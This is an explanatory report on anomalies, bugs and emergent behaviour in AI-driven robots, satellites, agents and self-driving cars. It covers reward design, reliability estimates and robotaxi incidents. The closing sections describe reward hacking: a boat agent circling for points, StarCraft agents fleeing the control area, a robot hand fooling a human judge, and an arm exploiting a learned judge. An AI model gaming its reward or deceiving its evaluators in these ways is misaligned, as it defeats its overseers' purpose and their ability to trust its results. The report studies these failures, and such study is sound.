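# Bugs and emergent behaviour in prototypes of AI-driven machines: what to expect and what to remove

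## What counts as a bug in a machine that learns

An AI-driven machine is a robot, vehicle, spacecraft or software agent in which a trained model chooses at least some of the actions. Prototypes of these machines misbehave, as most prototypes do, and their developers have to work out why and what, if anything, to change. In a conventional machine, they mostly look for mistakes, such as a loose wire or a wrong sign in a formula. A trained model may also do something nobody asked for because its training led it to, even when the wiring and code are correct, and this can look exactly like the result of a mistake.

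### An arm that does not start

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested four kinds of trained model on a cheap robot arm. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. In 282 of 1,340 attempts, it never started.

Cowling had logged the commands as well as the movements, and the commanded positions hardly differed from the starting position. The arm followed the model's commands, so the fault was not in the motors, a cable, or the software that carries commands to the motors, where a technician would suspect it. A fault there could have been repaired without changing the model.

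The model had learned this from its training data, so new motors would not have fixed it. These models learn to imitate many recordings of a person steering the arm through the task. Cowling's recordings typically began with 2.8 seconds in which the operator had not yet moved. Cowling cut those openings and retrained one of the four models, Diffusion Policy, which had failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After retraining, it failed to start in 15 of 150.

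The uncut recordings don't fully explain the freezing, because two of the other models learned from them and started every time. Cowling's partial explanation is that Diffusion Policy predicts about 1.6 seconds of movement at once, which is shorter than the idle opening, so for the first frames it is trained to predict only staying still. One of the models that never froze predicts 3.3 seconds, but the other predicts about as little as Diffusion Policy, and nobody has explained why it didn't freeze. Lighting also mattered. Cowling ran most tests in a dimmer room than the one in the recordings, and the Diffusion Policy models trained on uncut recordings started moving in 16 of 50 attempts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light.

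### Terms

An *anomaly*, such as the motionless arm, is any observed behaviour that differs from what the developers expected, before anyone has judged it good or bad. A *fault* is a flaw in code, hardware, configuration or data that can cause wrong behaviour, and a *failure* is an occasion when the machine does not do what it should. Lyu (2002) makes much the same distinction in *Software Reliability Theory*, where a failure is what the user perceives and a fault is its identified or suspected cause.

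Lyu, like many engineers, uses "bug" to mean a fault. That works well enough when a specification defines what the program should do, but a learned machine seldom has one that is detailed enough. It is therefore more useful to define a *bug* as an anomaly, or the fault behind it, that someone with a say in the decision has judged should be removed.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises from learning or from the interaction of parts. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) describes a long-known example that doesn't require learning, the "freezing robot problem". In a dense crowd, a planner that must avoid collisions rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops. Nobody programmed it to stand still in crowds; the behaviour results from applying a sensible rule among many people. A *disposition*, by contrast, is always learned. It is a tendency to act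 in a certain way across many different situations, so a single odd movement is not enough to show one.

### How a controller learns from reward

A *learned controller* is a part of a machine that chooses actions and is produced by training instead of written by a programmer. Imitation is one way to train it, and trial and error in simulation is another. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually well-documented example of the second. The team trained a controller on the ground and sent it up to InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. Once a second, the controller receives readings such as the pointing error, rotation rate and wheel speeds, and returns a torque for each wheel.

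The team trained the wheel controller with a *reward*, a number that training is meant to make as large as possible, and did not specify which torques to choose. In the first version, the controller received 11 points for each step in which the satellite was within about one degree of its target and perfectly still. It received at most 1 point for a step that brought the satellite closer to the target. If the satellite drifted away, the controller lost about 1 point when the drift was slowing and up to 2 when it was not. There were small further deductions for rotation and for the remaining error.

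Training then runs as a loop. The computer flies a simulated satellite with the current controller, adding some random variation to the commands. It records which commands led to high reward and adjusts the controller slightly to make similar commands more likely. The last stage of training alone took a billion steps of one second each, or about 32 years of simulated flight. The team also varied the simulated satellite, for instance by changing its resistance to turning by up to 15 percent, so that the controller would not depend on one exact value.

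At that last stage, the team wanted gentler rotation, so they added a penalty for turning fast. To prevent *reward hacking*, which means scoring a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, they also added a penalty for abrupt swings between commands.

Training produces a file of about 105 kilobytes, which holds the layout of a neural network and its numerical weights. An engineer can read every line of the program that loads this file and does the arithmetic, but will find no rule about when to brake or what to do if a wheel sticks. The satellite's software treats the network as a black box with inputs and outputs. Anyone can calculate the network's output for a particular set of readings, but they have to test it to learn how it behaves in general. The same is true of the network described in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*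 (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025), which was trained in simulation to steer NASA's Astrobee, a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station.

### Four causes of an anomaly

A machine may stand still because of an implementation fault, meaning a problem in its code, hardware or configuration. After power-up, InnoCube's wheels sometimes failed to respond to the controller for up to 20 seconds, however good its commands were.

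A robot may also stand still because its objective is wrong. Solo12, a four-legged robot, was rewarded for following a commanded speed and penalised for undesirable ways of moving. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the controller may learn not to walk, since standing still avoids several penalties. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) had described the same outcome when penalties on joint effort were high. Both projects addressed the problem by changing how the total reward was calculated. For Solo12, it became the speed reward minus *k* times the penalties. The value of *k* starts at zero and rises slowly to one during training, so that the robot learns to walk first and to walk well later.

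Bugs can also come from the gap between training conditions and the world. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) moved a controller from simulation to a real three-fingered hand that had to plug in a connector, and found that the change often made the controller idle.

The remaining cause is a learned disposition, in which case there is no broken part to find. The best example is a machine that moves when it should stand still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movement. The experimenters kept the scene fixed and varied only the instruction. On two versions of a model called GR00T, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it started, and the robot moved even when the task was impossible. Putting "if no task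 is given do not move" in front of the instruction did not stop any of the six model versions they tried.

These causes combine, and one often produces another. InnoCube's unresponsive wheels are both a hardware problem and a simulation gap, because the simulation left them out. *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes an open model for controlling robots, reports that a public dataset had a "do nothing" action at the first step of every demonstration. The model learned this data fault as a habit, and the robot froze. Correcting the dataset does not fix a model already trained on it, so the model has to be retrained. In this case, retraining without the bad steps stopped most of the freezing.

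Some stalls are hard to classify. In *CoachSI* (2026), two robot models managed single-step tasks in 79 and 86 percent of trials, but 97 percent of runs that stalled in a longer task made no further progress in the next 320 steps. Replacing the overall instruction with the correct next step made the robots 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, so they already had the skill. Experiments are needed to tell whether the objective, the data or a general tendency is to blame, and Cowling's retraining on trimmed recordings is about the simplest such experiment.

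### Surprise as a test of emergence

Engineers were arguing about this kind of behaviour well before the current models. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) complained that people used "emergence" as an excuse not to explain things, and proposed a test with three conditions. First, the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components. Second, an observer who knows that design in full describes what the running system does as a whole, and needs a different vocabulary to do so. Third, the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. Because people are easily surprised, the important factor is how hard the surprise is to dispel.

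Two imaginary robots show the difference between classical and emergent engineering. The first is a mail cart that follows lines on an office floor. Its engineer understands the geometry, lays the track, and expects no surprises. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprise" and regard it as the aim of classical engineering. The second robot collects litter at night, and its engineer produced it by simulated evolution. It picks up 72 percent of the rubbish in tests, which delights both the client and the engineer. But the engineer cannot explain the robot's strange routes in terms of sensors and motors, and can only run the evolution again if the client wants it to work differently. This is "emergent engineering", which relies on behaviour that the engineer cannot derive and tries to keep that behaviour within known bounds. Ronald and Sipper call this condition "unsurprising surprise".

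Cowling's arm passes the test for emergence at first and then partly fails it. The link between the recordings and the frozen arm was obscure until somebody looked at the opening seconds. After that it seems almost trivial, except that one model should have frozen and didn't. Emergence in this sense therefore depends partly on the observer. Ronald and Sipper accept this, writing that with years of experience a process becomes better understood and emergence subsides. Calling a behaviour emergent also doesn't settle whether it is a bug. InnoCube's controller kept working with wheels that misbehaved in ways its simulation had never included, and nobody would want to remove that ability.

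Engineers can use the test to judge how much testing a product needs. They trust classical designs because they know the limits within which the underlying theories hold. An emergent design has no such theory, and Ronald and Sipper conclude that only extremely rigorous testing can take its place. "Surprise" can also mean a kind of situation or failure that developers meet for the first time. The litter robot could go for years without producing this kind of surprise and still baffle its maker.

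### Who decides that something is a bug

An anomaly can be welcome, so someone has to decide which ones count as bugs. Widder and Le Goues (2024), in *What Is a ‘Bug’?*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, argue that this is always a judgement that depends on context and on who has the power to make it. The usual definitions compare what a program does with what its developer intended. In practice, they point out, researchers on automatic repair count a failing test as a bug, though tests fail for many other reasons. Teams get more bug reports than they can deal with, and maintainers often close reports as invalid or "won't fix". Sometimes a real mistake stays in because users have come to rely on it.

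Researchers have had good reasons both for treating a robot's idling as a bug and for treating it as a useful signal. The OpenVLA developers and Cowling treated pauses in the data as something to cut. Chen and colleagues noticed that robots tend to idle just before a difficult manoeuvre, where human demonstrators also pause, and that filtering out the pauses can reduce precision. They kept the pauses in the data, detected idling as it happened, and nudged the arm back towards its starting position so that it could try again. Success at the real connector task rose by 15 to 35 percentage points.

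An error that could kill someone is a bug whether or not powerful people label it one. Widder and Le Goues mention a numerical bug that could have killed crane operators, from a study of 115 software engineers and their ethical concerns. Many of those engineers struggled to get support for even straightforward fixes, because the work was too much or the client had not asked for it. Power determines whether anyone repairs the crane error, but it is a fault whatever a manager says, and a manager who leaves it in has judged badly.

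The essay's other example is closer to the machines at issue here. In Pittsburgh, food delivery robots waited for the crossing signal on the kerb ramps and left wheelchair users stranded in traffic lanes. The developers presumably wanted the robots to wait for the signal, so under a definition based on intent this would not be a bug. The essay calls it "surely a bug", which is strong language in an argument that what counts as a bug is subjective, but the harm makes it hard to disagree.

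It is harder to tell from the harm where the bug is. Driverless cars are generally built to stop in uncertain situations, as Fortune (2025) notes, and twice within four months large numbers of them stopped in traffic. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. During the power cut, requests came in faster than answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. By this account no component had broken. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution, and it then decided to make its cars more decisive.

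On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of a ring road. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that police spoke of a "system malfunction" and said nobody had reported injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a column on a Chinese news site and a weaker source, mentions several rear-end collisions. It says, more specifically, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped them where they were. If so, the cars stopped as designed, and the bug could be either the lost connection or a routine that treats a live traffic lane as a place of minimal risk. The column reports that a draft national standard reflects the second view and would require cars to cope on their own when communication fails.

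The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports, citing unnamed insiders, that China stopped issuing new licences before Baidu had commented on the cause. California's regulators likewise narrowed Waymo's *operating limits*, the places and conditions in which a machine may run and the tasks it may do, when they banned its cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one of the incidents behind the ban, in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police road block. Waymo then issued a recall, in the form of a software update, to correct how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. Within a year, the company had set out to correct both stopping too readily and not stopping readily enough, though nothing suggests that its earlier push for decisiveness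 caused the later problem.

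## Estimating how many ordinary defects to expect

Waymo issued its recall after its cars had malfunctioned on the road. A team with a new prototype wants to know beforehand how many faults to expect and how often they will cause failures. Bug counts from similar machines give a rough estimate of the number of faults, and simple mathematics turns that estimate into a limit on the failure rate. This method works fairly well for ordinary coding mistakes but badly for a machine that can meet a huge variety of rare situations, such as a car in traffic.

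### Bugs in other teams' code

In *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 885 bugs from 80 open-source projects for robots that use AI to control their bodies. They started from 6,813 problem reports and proposed changes, plus 17,127 recorded code changes. They kept a bug only if they could reproduce it or somebody had posted pictures or video showing how to. Six researchers, working in pairs, then labelled the cause of every bug.

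Most of the bugs (657) affected abilities that set these robots apart from older ones, such as grasping objects on request, learning from experience or practising in a detailed simulation. Only 118 had a cause specific to AI, such as a model whose output did not fit the next component's input. The others were ordinary programming mistakes. The most common was giving a variable the wrong value (174 bugs), followed by missing or misused access checks (165) and incorrect calls to other software (124).

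Ordinary coding errors can also look like bad decisions by the model. They caused 79 of the 104 cases in which the robot's AI produced unreliable output. A developer whose robot seems to make bad decisions has good reason to check the code around the model first.

Other faults arise between components that each work properly. Much robot software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs send each other messages. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects. They found 364 "interaction bugs" and analysed a random sample of 121. Of these, 83 arose between software components, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its surroundings.

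The largest group, with 23 bugs, came from connecting the nodes wrongly. In one example, a laser scanner publishes its data under the name "laser_scan" while the mapping node listens for "scan", so it never receives the data. Another 17 bugs came from nodes that sent data in the wrong form or misread what they received. In the 86 cases where the consequences were clear, the software crashed in 27, and the robot could not end an action properly in seven. One robot got stuck on its last speed command and kept moving.

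Faults in software agents also often arise where components connect. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied programs in which a language model plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. They gathered 13,602 closed reports and completed fixes from 40 projects, used GPT-4.1 to discard items that were not about bugs, and examined a sample of 385 faults by hand. Data schema mismatches, in which one component produces data in a form that another cannot accept, caused 28.0 percent of the faults. Dependency drift, in which outside software that the agent relies on changes, caused 21.9 percent. A team can guard against much of this with fairly little effort by checking the format of every message and keeping every library at a fixed version.

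Self-driving cars have the longest history of such counts. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, using records up to mid-2019. Badly implemented algorithms caused 139 bugs, and repairing one took 104 lines of code on average. Wrong configuration caused 136, and more than half of those stopped the software from compiling. The path-planning component had 135 bugs, compared with 83 in the component that interprets camera, radar and laser data. Both systems have changed since, so the proportions are mainly of historical interest.

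### What bug reports leave out

None of these studies gives a failure rate, because the reports do not include how many hours the robots ran or how far the cars drove. A fault that occurs every minute and one that occurs once a year each count as one bug.

The counts also over-represent bugs that are easy to reproduce and repair. Liao and colleagues dropped reports that they could not reproduce, and the ROS study by Chen and colleagues dropped bugs without an available fix. A learned disposition could easily be excluded on both grounds. One example is GR00T's tendency to move when it should stand still, which nobody can correct by editing a line of code. AI's share of the problems is therefore probably larger than 118 bugs in 885.

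Bug counts also depend on what developers look for. Apollo had more bugs that affected driving than Autoware did, but Garcia and colleagues warn that Apollo's developers may have paid more attention to them. Only five of the 499 reports were explicitly about safety or security. People who reported software crashes rarely mentioned whether the car could still drive safely, so it is hard to tell how dangerous those bugs were. All four studies used public code, mostly from popular projects, but a prototype is often neither public nor popular.

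A developer can get a rough starting number from the bug counts of two self-driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Apollo had 243 known bugs in about 345,000 lines of code, or 0.7 per thousand lines, and Autoware had about 1.2 per thousand, not counting duplicates. About a quarter of these bugs were build errors or documentation mistakes, which would not normally make a moving car fail, but the counts also leave out every bug that nobody had found. One fault per thousand lines, or 100 in a prototype with 100,000 lines, is a reasonable first guess, though it could easily be several times too low.

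### From a number of faults to a failure rate

How often a machine with 100 faults will fail depends on how often each fault causes a failure, which nobody knows in advance. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on the failure rate that doesn't require knowing this.

Suppose a fault causes failures at random, at an average rate of λ per hour of use, and developers remove it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it survives t hours of use is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If it survives, its failure rate is still λ, so its expected contribution to the overall failure rate after t hours is λ times its chance of survival, or λe^(−λt).

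This contribution is small for a frequent fault, which the developers have almost certainly removed by then, and for a very rare fault, which hardly ever causes a failure. It is largest at λ = 1/t, where the derivative of λe^(−λt) with respect to λ, (1 − λt)e^(−λt), is zero. After 1,000 hours, for instance, the fault that contributes most is one that causes a failure once per 1,000 hours on average. Substituting λ = 1/t into λe^(−λt) gives 1/(e·t), the most any single fault can contribute. Failure rates add up, so N faults together contribute at most N/(e·t).

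For 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.037 failures per hour. The machine should then average at least about 27 hours between failures. Ten times as much use raises this to about 270 hours. Ten robots that run the same software for 100 hours each also provide 1,000 hours of use, if the team corrects each fault on all ten as soon as it appears on one.

Few robot developers find the cause of every failure on the first attempt. If they need three failures per diagnosis, Bishop and Bloomfield multiply the limit by three, which cuts the 27 hours to about 9. Strictly, this adjustment fits a team with a one-in-three chance of finding a fault each time it causes a failure. If every fault had to cause exactly three failures before the team found it, the worst case would be slightly over 7 hours.

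The result rests on several assumptions. Removing one fault must not change how often the others cause failures. The machine must continue to be used in the same way, so that each fault keeps the same failure rate. The developers must correct each fault immediately and without mistakes, or the number of failures per correction must at least be known. They also need a good estimate of N or an overestimate.

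Prototypes break most of these rules, but that doesn't always make the limit useless. When a robot takes up a new kind of work, hours of use count from zero for the faults that only this work can trigger, and failures become more frequent for a while. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to apply again once the robot has spent long enough on everything it does. Hours also count from zero for a fault introduced by a repair. If a repair at hour 900 adds a fault, that fault has had only 100 hours of use by hour 1,000, so its greatest possible contribution to the failure rate is ten times that of an original fault. Replacing a learned controller with a retrained one is more serious, because retraining can change many behaviours at once. It is safer to count all of the new controller's hours from zero.

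Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with several sets of records. In one experiment, on three programs with 31 distinct faults between them, most of the observed times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. One was far shorter because an earlier correction had introduced a new fault. For a telephone exchange, they assumed 175 faults, 50% more than were known. The exchange sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the limit required, but it did worse after heavy use, apparently because engineers were installing it at new sites. A robot that moves from its laboratory to a customer's building faces a similar change of conditions.

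The limit is deliberately pessimistic. A machine can reach it only if all its faults cause failures equally often, and the rates of real faults vary widely. If those rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, for instance from one failure an hour to one in 100,000 hours, the actual failure rate could be about a quarter of the limit.

### A very long list of rare surprises

The calculation is most useful when N is fairly small. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, illustrates the problem with a large N in his 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*. He describes two cars that each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. One car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. At first, nobody could tell the cars apart by their failure rates.

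Their developers now test each car for a billion miles and fix every surprise they find. In the car with 100 surprises, each would turn up about ten times in that distance if nobody fixed it, so the developers are very unlikely to miss any. Testing the car with 100,000 reveals about 1,000 surprises, almost all of them different. Fixing them leaves about 99,000, so the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

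| | Car with 100 surprises | Car with 100,000 surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises before testing | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Share of surprises found in a billion miles | almost all | about 1 percent |
| Average distance between surprises afterwards | billions of miles | 1.01 million miles |
| Minimum distance according to Bishop and Bloomfield's limit | 27 million miles | 27,000 miles |

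Bishop and Bloomfield's limit holds for both cars. For the car with 100 surprises, it guarantees that surprises become at least 27 times rarer. For the other car, it guarantees only 27,000 miles between surprises, although the car already went a million before testing. The guarantee would not reach a million miles until the car had driven about 37 billion. After 100 billion miles, the limit would be exact, and surprises would be only 2.7 times rarer than before testing.

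Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver. If Waymo's cars were like the car with 100,000 surprises, driving that far and fixing the surprises found along the way would have removed about 0.2 percent of them. Nobody knows how many surprises there really are, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the statistical term for a pattern in which rare events are so numerous that together they matter a great deal.

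### What a clean run proves

A team may prefer to leave the machine unchanged and see how long it runs without failing. By the "rule of three", if the machine completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

If the true chance of failure is p per trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so a machine with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n trials without a failure less than 5 percent of the time.

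Suppose a robot arm picks up 300 objects and drops none. Its makers can claim a drop rate below 1 percent, but not that it never drops anything. If it had dropped one object, they would have had to divide about 4.7 by 300, instead of 3, and could only have claimed a rate below 1.6 percent.

Under the same rule, cars need very long test distances because serious crashes are rare. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis as a benchmark. The taxis drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive three times that distance, about 400 million miles, without a critical crash to show that it was at least as good. RAND, an American research organisation, gives a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American roads in 2013,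 so the fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

Trials must be independent and typical of how people will use the machine. If all 300 objects had been the same ball on the same table, the trials would have shown only that the arm can pick up that ball. Cowling's untrimmed models started far more often in bright light than in dim light, so hundreds of attempts in one light level would have given a misleading rate for the other.

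The machine must also stay the same throughout, so a team that changes its controller after 200 clean trials has to start again to use the rule of three. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit allows repairs along the way but gives a much lower figure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the rule of three gives an average of at least 333 hours between failures, compared with at least 27 under Bishop and Bloomfield's limit for a machine that began with 100 faults.

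### Estimating how much nobody has seen

A team can't use either method to judge whether its list of surprises is short or long. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, can help. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events observed.

Suppose a delivery robot's log contains 50 anomalies of 20 different kinds, and 12 of those kinds have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a kind the team has never seen is 12/50, or 24 percent.

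This works because each anomaly in the log can be treated as if it were the next one. Someone who had seen only the other 49 would find it new only if no others of its kind were in the log. That is true of 12 of the 50, so the next anomaly should be new about 24% of the time.

The estimate distinguishes Koopman's two cars, which looked identical at the start. Suppose both drive a billion miles without any repairs and meet about 1,000 surprises each. In the car with 100 possible surprises, nearly every kind has turned up several times, so the estimated chance that the next one will be new is close to zero. In the other car, about 990 of the 1,000 have turned up only once, so the estimated chance is 99 percent. Both cars still meet one surprise per million miles. For the second car, multiplying that rate by 99 percent gives the rate that would remain if developers fixed everything they had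 seen. The result is one per 1.01 million miles, as before, and the team can calculate it without knowing that 100,000 surprises are possible.

The difference between the two cars can begin to show well before a billion miles. After 20 million miles, the car with 100,000 surprises would have met about 20, probably all different, while the car with 100 would probably have met one or two of its surprises twice. Such repeats are weak evidence at first, but the evidence gets stronger as the miles accumulate, and the team can start collecting it on the first day.

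Repairs complicate the count, because a fixed anomaly stops appearing. A team can correct for this by recording each time the situation that caused the anomaly recurs, even if the machine now handles it correctly. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides anomalies into kinds. Far more of them will look new if a collision with each different chair counts as its own kind. The estimate gives a harmless wobble the same weight as a fatal crash, so it makes sense to calculate it separately for dangerous anomalies.

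### Whether developers can catch enough of them

Koopman now believes the list is too long. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as something the training data under-represent, however common it is in the world. Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones.

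Many edge cases consist entirely of ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if a pedestrian has a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any good training set would include pedestrians, poles and signs, but the right action depends on how they combine, and the number of combinations is practically infinite. Koopman adds that retraining on a known problem may not work, and cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

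Koopman concedes that developers need to catch only enough cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not every case. Koopman calls that point "easily a decade away", if it is possible to reach at all, and expects the industry to keep relying on remote assistants until then. These are people a car can contact for help. This works only if the car detects that it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has the time and means to act, and makes the right decision.

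Any of these can go wrong. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's assistants received more requests than they could answer in time. In January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin prompted an assistant to check whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. According to *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, a 2026 talk by Koopman, the assistant answered no, and the car drove past a stopped school bus whose lights were flashing.

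How much testing reduces surprises depends heavily on whether each repair fixes one surprise or a whole family of them. Koopman assumes it fixes one. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, an older essay on the forum LessWrong, supports this assumption by arguing that the world varies in so many ways at once that it has exponentially many unusual situations, and patching one doesn't fix the others. That seems too strong for a learned controller, whose purpose is to generalise from examples. If Koopman's 100,000 surprises fell into 1,000 families of 100, and each repair fixed a whole family, a billion miles of testing would make surprises about 2.7 times rarer instead of 1 percent rarer. A repair can also fail to fix even one surprise completely, as happened with the school buses.

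A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they come up. Another replied that such software is still full of bugs and does not need to be very reliable. Prototypes also differ in how reliable they need to be. If a warehouse robot stops and waits whenever it can't handle a situation, its makers can tolerate many small failures while they fix the bugs, but they can't do this with a car at motorway speed.

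Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, shares some of Koopman's caution. According to Pplware's *Waymo revela o erro que está a impedir a Tesla*, he reckons that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. He warns against choosing the technology that improves fastest at first, because its progress may level off too early, and he expects this to happen to cars that rely on cameras alone. In a dust storm in Phoenix, a Waymo car's cameras saw almost nothing while its laser sensor clearly detected a pedestrian. Better sensors reduce the surprises caused by poor visibility, but they help much less with the stop sign in the worker's hand, which the car may see clearly and still misunderstand.

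A car with a long list of surprises can still be safer than a human driver. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports Waymo's figure of 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It also reports that on the Fourth of July at least two of the company's cars drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco. In a letter that month, a federal regulator rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The regulator has a point, since a fleet of thousands will regularly meet fires and police cordons, and developers can plan for them in advance.

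Some developers try to find rare cases without driving all those miles. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, counts missing evidence against its own system, which gives its engineers a reason to explore situations they know little about. At the University of Michigan, Mcity surrounds a real test car with virtual vehicles that AI has trained to make dangerous manoeuvres. It reports that this can cut the necessary test miles by 99.99 percent, which would reduce a billion miles to 100,000. The saving applies to hazards that the virtual vehicles can create, and Koopman's old objection to simulation was that it tests only what somebody has thought of.

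## Unplanned behaviour to expect from learned controllers

Training by trial and error goes well beyond what anybody has thought of, unlike the simulated tests that Koopman criticised. The controller tries millions of actions, and training reinforces whatever scores well. Developers can't list every surprise that may result, but they can look for the few kinds of gap that cause most of them.

### Why training finds what designers leave out

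*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that DeepMind and physicists in Lausanne trained for a real tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. The controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do that again, so the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. It then held the plasma stable without the strain.

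The controller's reward did not account for strain, and the software allowed it to use every coil. Training therefore gave equal reward to two ways of holding the plasma equally well, even if one of them might break the reactor. Any physicist would have ruled that one out immediately, which is probably why nobody wrote the rule down. Only the reward and the constraints that developers have built in limit what a controller learns.

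Exploiting a gap in the training setup is often easier than doing the task. Researchers who trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II saw the reward rise and thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's own program, a fairly competent player, then took over the fighting. Random variation is likely to produce this behaviour sooner than skilled fighting, because leaving the area only takes walking, while winning a battle takes precise coordination between several units.

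Dharna and colleagues present 26 such cases, 16 of them newly documented. They continue the work of Lehman, Clune and colleagues, whose *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gathered 32 cases from simulated evolution. In simulated evolution, a computer repeatedly copies the best-scoring designs with small random changes. Developers closed most of the gaps in these cases long ago, but similar ones keep appearing in new machines.

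### A reward for the wrong thing

The best-known case of reward hacking dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean a good race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being knocked over. It turned in a large circle and timed its laps to hit all three as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players.

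Nobody could have predicted this behaviour from the scoring rule alone. The same rule might have produced a decent racer if the targets had not reappeared or had been further apart. Developers have to examine the reward and the machine's environment together.

Correcting a reward can create a new loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose off the ground. Scores on this measure improved nearly tenfold because the creatures became long poles with heavy heads. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the originally lowest block high into the air.

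### A judge that the controller can fool

If no formula captures the task, a person can judge the results. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by repeatedly showing a person two video clips and asking which looked closer to success. The person saw the scene from only one angle, so the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

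Many teams now use a trained model as the judge because human judges are slow and expensive. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models as judges of real robots' attempts and found large gaps in accuracy that varied between robots and scenes. It also reports that more accurate judges generally train better controllers, and that even small mistakes by the judge can affect what the controller learns.

High overall accuracy is not enough, however. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of several. They started from a diffusion policy, the type of model that froze in Cowling's tests, and rewarded it using Robometer, a judge that estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt. Training raised the success rate from 17 to 27 percent, but it also raised the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer from 14 to 25 percent. When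 the team instead based the reward on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

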